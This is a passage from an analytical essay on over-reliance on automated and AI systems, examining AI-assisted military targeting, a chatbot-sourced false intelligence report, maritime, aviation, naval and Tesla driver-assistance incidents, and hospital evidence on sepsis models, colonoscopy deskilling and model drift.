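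The evidence so far therefore points mainly to bad data and missing checks. Officers relied too much on a database entry, which is different from trusting an autonomous system's judgment. There are also signs of dependence. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that the targeting profession had withered over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. In the same interview, he held commands responsible for verifying their intelligence and saw no excuse for failing to do so.

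The military was slow to learn from the strike. CNN reported that two reviews finished within a week indicated US responsibility, but that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third review, which examines all the relevant intelligence. In April, Central Command had received the findings of a separate investigation. Sources said it let only a handful of officers see the details, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used them. An official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third review and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

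Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its use of AI. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that it made Maven a formal programme with long-term status in March, within weeks of the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and increased its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compared each target with public maps might well have flagged the school. It would help much less if it drew on the same databases as the people it was checking, because it would repeat their mistakes.

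### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

An error by AI itself seems to have started another incident in the same war. In spring 2026, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to board the ship. CNN reported in September that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

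*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

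This case looks more like over-reliance than anything known about Minab does. The analyst had the intelligence about the manifest and could presumably have compared it with the chatbot's answer. CNN's account doesn't show whether the analyst tried to compare them and was misled, or passed the answer on unread, and those two failures would need different remedies.

The report looked like any other intelligence report, and the people who received it may not have known that a chatbot had supplied its main claim. Readers normally assume that a person has weighed the evidence behind such a document. The analyst put an unchecked answer into the usual format, which removed the clearest sign that it needed checking. The recipients trusted the intelligence process, so distrusting chatbots would not have helped them unless someone had told them that one was involved.

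Pentagon principles require people to exercise appropriate judgment over AI, but CNN found that organisations used different systems and safety procedures and had no common standard for verifying AI output. Such a standard might have required the analyst to attach the manifest or mark the claim as machine-generated, and either step would have allowed a check before any aircraft took off.

The late check is weak evidence that human oversight works. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a war, so officials had an unusually strong reason to go back to the original intelligence. They might not have given the same attention to a false report about a truck or a warehouse.

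CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but outsiders can't yet check that claim against the cargo.

### How often the same reliance does no harm

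Like the Tesla crash reports, these investigations omit the times when the same reliance did no harm, which makes it easy to overestimate how much the reliance contributed to the harm. Suppose that operators accept a system's output without checking 95 percent of the time, and that checking makes no difference to the outcome. Unchecked acceptance would still precede 95 percent of the disasters. To find out whether checking helps, an investigator would need to compare how often things go wrong with and without it.

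The Patriot case comes closest to providing the missing numbers. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably against the ninth. Crews who trusted its classifications therefore had good results in those cases, but terrible results in two others, when the tracks were friendly aircraft. Nobody knows how often crews saw a false track and held fire, so it is impossible to say how readily they accepted wrong classifications.

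Much less is known about the strikes on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and called all of them legitimate, although news organisations reported damage to civilian sites. Counting one wrongly coded school among 13,000 targets would give a misleadingly low error rate, because the school became known through the deaths of more than a hundred children. A strike on an empty former barracks would probably have been recorded as a success.

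Shabibi (2026) tried to get closer to a rate in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after an early version of Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures come from Airwars and are summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
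|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum number killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the standard that strikes there had to meet. That change could explain the whole increase. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous either.

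A better comparison would separate strikes that used AI from strikes that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. According to Airwars, the Pentagon did not publicly say that AI had helped choose the targets of particular strikes until February 2024, more than six years after Maven reached Somalia.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Militaries could investigate a random sample of strikes, including ones that nobody had complained about, and record what the operators had checked in each. They could then estimate how often the system was wrong and how often people caught its errors.

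## Investigations of systems kept in use after they degraded

Even a carefully measured error rate can go out of date, and people often keep using a system after that happens. In four cases, investigators have established much about when performance fell, who knew, and what else the operators could have relied on.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board and an autopilot that steered by satellite navigation (GPS). Fifty-two minutes later, the GPS antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading alone, ignoring any sideways push from wind or current. The ship drifted 17 miles west of its route and ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 the next evening, more than 33 hours after the cable failed. Nobody was hurt, but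 damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them on this trip. The receiver could have set off a louder alarm, but nobody had connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot couldn't read the mark because its designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to stop sending positions. The NTSB found that the main console therefore switched to estimated positions with no visible change.

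As a safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, so the autopilot was comparing two estimates that both left out the same drift. The officers' hourly check had a similar flaw. They plotted the GPS position on a chart and saw that it was on the planned route, but the autopilot was steering to keep that position on the route.

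The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land and so could be used to check the GPS independently. After the grounding, it showed the ship's true position. The officers regarded it as a backup in case GPS failed, so it didn't help them with a failure they hadn't noticed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then.

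The crew missed or ignored other signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the entrance, but glare kept him from seeing it by eye, and he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights, probably on Nantucket's radio towers, that would not normally be visible from the shipping lanes. They later reported blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did not act on either report. The depth alarm should have sounded in the last hour, but someone had left it at zero, the setting used in port.

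The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, along with poor training by the cruise line, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. The evidence for over-reliance is unusually good because the officers had a working alternative within reach and many hours to use it.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left-hand one read −8 feet when the aircraft was nearly 2,000 feet up, but did not flag the reading as an error. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left-hand altimeter and cut the engines to idle as if the aircraft were touching down. The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept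 raising the nose to stay on the path to the runway as the aircraft slowed. This account comes from the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010).

The pilots wanted idle power at first, because air traffic control had brought them in above the normal approach path and they needed to slow down and descend. The display read "RETARD", which could mean either a normal descent setting or the touchdown setting. A timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows the speed falling below the selected 144 knots about a minute after the engines went to idle. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. The pilots got the throttles fully forward nine seconds after the warning, but by then the aircraft was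 too low to recover.

The pilots knew that something was wrong with the left altimeter. A landing-gear warning had sounded at 8,000 feet, about ten minutes before the crash, and the captain had mentioned the altimeter. But Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, argues that the pilots would have thought they had isolated the fault because they were using the right-hand autopilot. Boeing's manuals and training did not tell pilots that the autothrottle still took its height readings from the left altimeter.

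Flight data showed 148 wrong height readings on this aircraft over ten months and 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few. Some were outside the range the cockpit displayed, and others had no noticeable effect. The problem had occurred twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, according to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*. The Dutch Safety Board found two earlier flights on which the autothrottle had entered the same touchdown setting too early. Neither crew recorded it, because the problem couldn't be reproduced on the ground or didn't recur on the return flight.

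Turkish Airlines had been raising altimeter problems with Boeing since 2001. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two cases in which a false height had put the autothrottle into its touchdown setting. It decided that this was not a safety problem, because it thought the fault was unlikely to occur below 500 feet and expected pilots to notice and take over. Boeing later estimated that altimeters across the fleet of newer 737s had given wrong heights without flagging them 456 times in 2008. That estimate looks far too low if a single aircraft had 148 wrong heights in ten months, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of error.

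### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, whose crew shot down a US jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, had two main systems for recognising friendly aircraft. Link 16 is a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends an electronic query to an aircraft, and the British Tornado failed to answer such a query in 2003.

Link 16 and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had both been failing for weeks. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 had regular outages, including one of about three hours that ended a little over two hours before the shootdown. IFF had broken down repeatedly, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. TWZ reports that IFF sometimes showed old data and sometimes failed to match its data with those from another tracking network. The crew did not properly report these faults up the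 chain of command.

A new watch took over in the ship's combat centre while jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The new operators did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", the operators took them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship fired a missile at each. One destroyed its target after both aviators had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

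An example with invented numbers shows why the missing information mattered. Suppose 18 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles approach a ship. If IFF fails to identify 1 in 100 friendly aircraft, an "unknown" contact has a 92 percent chance of being a missile. If it fails to identify 1 in 3, 6 aircraft will show up as unknown alongside the 2 missiles, and the chance drops to 25 percent. An unknown contact would look the same on the screen in both cases, so an operator has to know how well IFF is working to judge what "unknown" means.

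Some of the other checks were also weaker than usual. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. Still, the investigators found "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire.

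The Navy's investigation attributes the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. It also cites over-reliance on the ship's technology, but puts most of the blame on the commanding officer, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, poor cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge mistakes, but not the equipment. That omission matters because the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in its ships' combat system. The ship had also spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. Because the Navy removed much of the report before publishing it, outsiders can't tell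 how much each cause contributed.

The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and skills, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged a "questioning attitude".

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can obscure the cameras' view, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the view is too poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether that software works.

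NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed review that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no warning until just before impact. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA was also checking whether six more crashes were related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

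According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly, or even that they were supposed to step in. Tesla knew more than the drivers did. It reported the November 2023 fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

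In 2024, Tesla also changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and has also asked what Tesla gave up in reducing false detections and needless braking. Tesla may have had a good reason to change the alert, such as avoiding the cry-wolf effect, but a driver who is looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message.

Tesla's publicity may also have encouraged too much trust. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision, but it wrote on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who has read that post has little reason to take over in heavy snow.

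The driver's own view of the road is the independent check here, but fog and glare impair human eyes as well as cameras, so the driver and the system may miss the same car. Radar would probably have complemented the cameras better, because fog and glare hardly affect it. Drivers can, however, see the fog and slow down.

Nine crashes are too few to show whether people are safer driving in fog with FSD or without it. The true number of crashes may be higher, because NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each mode, but a fair comparison would also require separate figures for miles driven in poor visibility. The inquiry was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions to answer by 12 August. NHTSA had not concluded that the vehicles were defective.

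### Why use continued

| Case | When performance fell | Who knew | What the display showed | Independent check | How long use went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | 52 minutes after departure | Nobody on board | Small "SOL" and "DR"; main console unchanged | Loran-C, depth alarm, buoys, lookouts | About 33 hours |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Repeatedly over at least ten months | Airline and Boeing knew of the fault; pilots knew of it but not its effect on power | −8 feet, "RETARD" and a falling airspeed | Right altimeter, airspeed display | Months; about a minute and a half at idle power before the stall warning |
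| USS Gettysburg | Weeks before the shootdown | Some of the crew, but not the new watch | Friendly jets as "unknown" | Voice radio and other sensors, some of them impaired | Weeks |
| Tesla FSD | Whenever glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras | Tesla knew of crashes; drivers may not have known of the problem | No alert, or one just before impact | The driver's view of the road | NHTSA has asked Tesla for timings |

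The simplest reason people keep using a degraded system is *silent failure*, in which they don't know that it has degraded. The stale target data at Minab failed in this way, and clinical prediction models can too. Dekker points out that to detect a silent failure, people may have to notice that something has not happened. On flight 1951, the aircraft did not stop slowing down and the autothrottle did not change mode. Both are much harder to spot than a sudden movement or a flashing light.

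Sometimes people know about a fault but have come to treat it as normal. The Royal Majesty's officers had often seen their GPS lose the satellites for a few minutes, and had worked out which buttons to press to keep the radar map usable until the signal returned. The altimeter in the Turkish aircraft gave a wrong height about once every eight flights, nearly always without consequences. Much as in the trust-lag model, people who see few bad results have little reason to lower their trust. Any one person may also not see the full pattern. Each Turkish crew saw only an incident or two. The flight recorder had captured all 148, but the airline did not use that data as a main source for maintenance.

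Knowledge can also disappear when one person hands over to another. The Gettysburg's new watch did not learn about the IFF fault. On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer didn't tell his replacement that he had identified the entrance buoy only by radar, so the replacement accepted the identification without knowing the reason to doubt it. Airline crews hand over largely through the aircraft's technical log, so when the two earlier Turkish crews wrote nothing down, the next pilots had no warning.

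The last reason is that operators may have no workable fallback. This applied least to the Royal Majesty, where Loran-C could have replaced GPS at once. The Turkish pilots could have set the engine power by hand. The Gettysburg's crew were much worse off, because several of their ways of identifying aircraft had failed or weakened at the same time, while the ship was defending the group against missiles. A Tesla driver can always take the wheel, but this may not help if the warning comes a second before impact. A poor fallback explains some of the continued use, but in at least two of the four cases people had a good alternative and did not know they needed it.

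### The problem of hindsight

Investigators know which signs turned out to matter, and this can make a mistake look more obvious than it was. Dekker distinguishes information that was available from information that people could realistically have noticed, given their displays and other work. The falling airspeed was available to the Turkish pilots, but they were finishing the landing checklist while it fell.

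The Dutch Safety Board replies, in effect, that the crew should not have been doing the checklist so late. The airline's rules required them to abandon the landing if they had not finished preparing by 1,000 feet, partly so that they would be free to watch their instruments. The Board's argument depends little on hindsight, because the rule applied before anyone knew how the flight would end. But Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and if crews often finish their checklists late and still land safely, breaking the rule explains less than it seems to.

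Investigators can avoid much of the problem if they judge decisions by what people knew at the time. The Royal Majesty's second officer reported a buoy he hadn't seen, which would have been wrong even if the ship had reached Boston safely.

Boeing's decision in 2004 is harder to judge. By the end of 2003, airlines had reported five cases of the autothrottle entering its touchdown setting because of a false height reading, in about 12 million flight hours. Such cases were very rare, and Boeing had some reason to expect pilots to cope. But it already knew what the fault could do, and telling pilots which altimeter the autothrottle used would have taken very little effort. The Board was therefore right that Boeing should have warned them, even if a crash seemed unlikely.

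Dekker also criticises the manufacturer's advice to pilots after the crash, which was in effect to mistrust the automation and watch it more closely. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the advice did not change a design in which one bad sensor could cut the power. A busy pilot also can't tell from a general warning which of many systems to doubt. By 2006, Boeing had software for newer aircraft that compared the two altimeters, but it did not always prevent the fault, and about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, couldn't use it.

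### When stopping is also dangerous

It is sometimes right to keep using a degraded system. If an altimeter failed before take-off, a Boeing rule barred pilots from using the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether the rule should also apply to failures in flight. Boeing objected that an aircraft has two altimeters so that one can take over from the other, and that extending the rule would deprive pilots of working equipment. It also said that a checklist needs a clear trigger, and that this fault gave no warning.

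Boeing's objection is reasonable, but the backup did not take over on flight 1951, because the left altimeter had not detected its own error. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information and said Boeing could have sent pilots a bulletin instead. Pilots who knew about the link could have kept the autopilot on and controlled the engine power themselves.

Switching off FSD at the wrong moment could also cause a crash. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need several seconds to understand what is happening on the road, and heavy fog makes this harder. An early warning while the car slows down would be safer than a sudden handover, but it would also cause more false alarms.

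The cruiser Gettysburg had the strongest case for staying in service with a degraded identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and the Gettysburg was in charge of its group's air defence. Withdrawing it until engineers had repaired the IFF system could have exposed thousands of sailors on the other ships to attack.

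Even a crew that knew about the fault might sometimes be right to fire. In the example with 18 aircraft and 2 missiles, an unknown contact has a 25 percent chance of being a missile when IFF is working badly. If the crew can't check further, firing is the better choice when letting a missile through would do more than three times as much harm as shooting down a friendly jet. A jet carries one or two people, while a missile that hits a warship can kill dozens. But if the crew has a few seconds, a radio call to the carrier is well worth making at 25 percent, though far fewer officers would wait to make one at 92 percent.

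## Hospital records of weak tools, lost skill and drift

Outsiders can't tell how often the Gettysburg's faulty equipment misled its crew before the shootdown, or how well the crew would have done without it. Armed forces rarely publish the records needed to answer such questions, but hospitals can often answer them about their own tools. Hospital records cover patients from before, during and after a tool's use, including patients it never flagged, and usually show what happened to them.

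### A weak alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and doctors often can't be sure of it until afterwards. Federal agencies also judge US hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gave the hospitals another reason to want help.

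In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used the company's record-keeping software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was probably the easiest tool for many of them to adopt, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

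Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so it caught 33 percent of cases, and 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 18 percent of cases. Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. This figure is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

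Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped. That could still be worthwhile, since an assessment is a small burden compared with a death. But staff may stop responding to alerts, as people in the cry-wolf experiments did. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded to them.

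Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but that the model had learned to predict which cases clinicians recognised and when they recognised them. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. When researchers later gave it only data from before a patient's tests or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). A doctor who took such an alert as a second opinion would partly have been counting the same evidence twice.

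The model also did worse where staff needed it most. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it performed less well at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several illnesses.

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the revised model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original.

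The revised model is clearly better, but these figures overstate its performance. It can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there. The test also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so prompting those orders could help an alert count as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

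The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is judged by patient or by individual score. The usual method counts the model as correct if a patient's score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. But nurses receive alerts hour by hour and need to know whether to act now. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the revised model had an area under the curve of 0.86 by patient but only 0.62 by score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues likewise found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case starting in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts would reduce the number but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

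In August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, 731 hospitals were using the revised model and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that independent researchers did the evaluation, and that its publication did not oblige Epic or the hospitals to respond by any date. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health care journalist, that critical studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the revised model, but patients at hospitals that still use the original don't benefit from the revision.

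None of this shows whether the original model did more harm than good. That depends on whether staff watched unflagged patients less closely, which the evaluations did not measure. Hospitals may have come to need the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently for a fairer test, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

### Did colonoscopists lose skill?

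The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because of a trial there, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

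The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, without AI | Change in points |
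|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

Most of the drop happened at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because if those centres had an unusually good autumn, their rates would have fallen anyway.

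The mix of patients also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking, so they couldn't adjust fully for either.

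The colonoscopies done *with* AI in the second period make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be chance. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that even the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients may have had fewer growths to find. If there were fewer growths, part of the fall without AI had nothing to do with skill. Figures from similar centres that had no AI that winter would have helped to separate these explanations.

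If there was a real effect, inattention is a more likely cause than forgetting. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill that old. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. Two critics, Levartovsky and Kopylov, inferred from the same experiment that doctors wait for the machine's markings instead of searching. The growths the doctors missed may also have been minor, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

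In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can leave detection to a reliable tool may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the study contains no evidence that the Polish doctors got better at anything else. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

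A larger Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
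|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect would fit inattention better than forgetting.

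The trial doesn't refute the Polish study, however. The experienced Norwegians found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, and doctors who ignore a tool have little reason to lose skill. The trial also didn't count growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors began to miss. Its confidence interval for the experienced group is also consistent with a fall to about 23 percent.

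Other evidence is broadly consistent with the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence of lost skill. A temporary drop in attention seems plausible, but a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is so far unproven. Neither would amount to dependence, since the Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients.

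### How a model goes out of date

Medical researchers use the term *drift* when a prediction model gets worse because the patients, records or treatment have changed while its formula has stayed the same. During the pandemic, for example, hospitals began using new diagnosis codes, and models trained on the old ones got worse, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*.

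Drift can be slow and fairly mild. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than it would have in the earlier period, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Some models hardly drift at all. One hospital monitored a tool for deciding on blood cultures for a year during the pandemic and saw no decline, though the tool's training data included no COVID-19 patients (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*).

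The Epic model's behavior changed much faster. Wong, Cao and colleagues found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent in the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21 percent in the three weeks after. Part of the reason was that hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left them with sicker patients. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43 percent, and having fewer healthy patients can't explain that increase.

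At the University of Michigan, nurses noticed the change and complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. This quick response showed that the hospital could still do without the model. But nobody had measured whether the alerts had become less accurate, and many may have been correct warnings about very ill people. The nurses noticed because the model was sending more alerts. If it had started to miss more cases instead, they would have had much less reason to complain.

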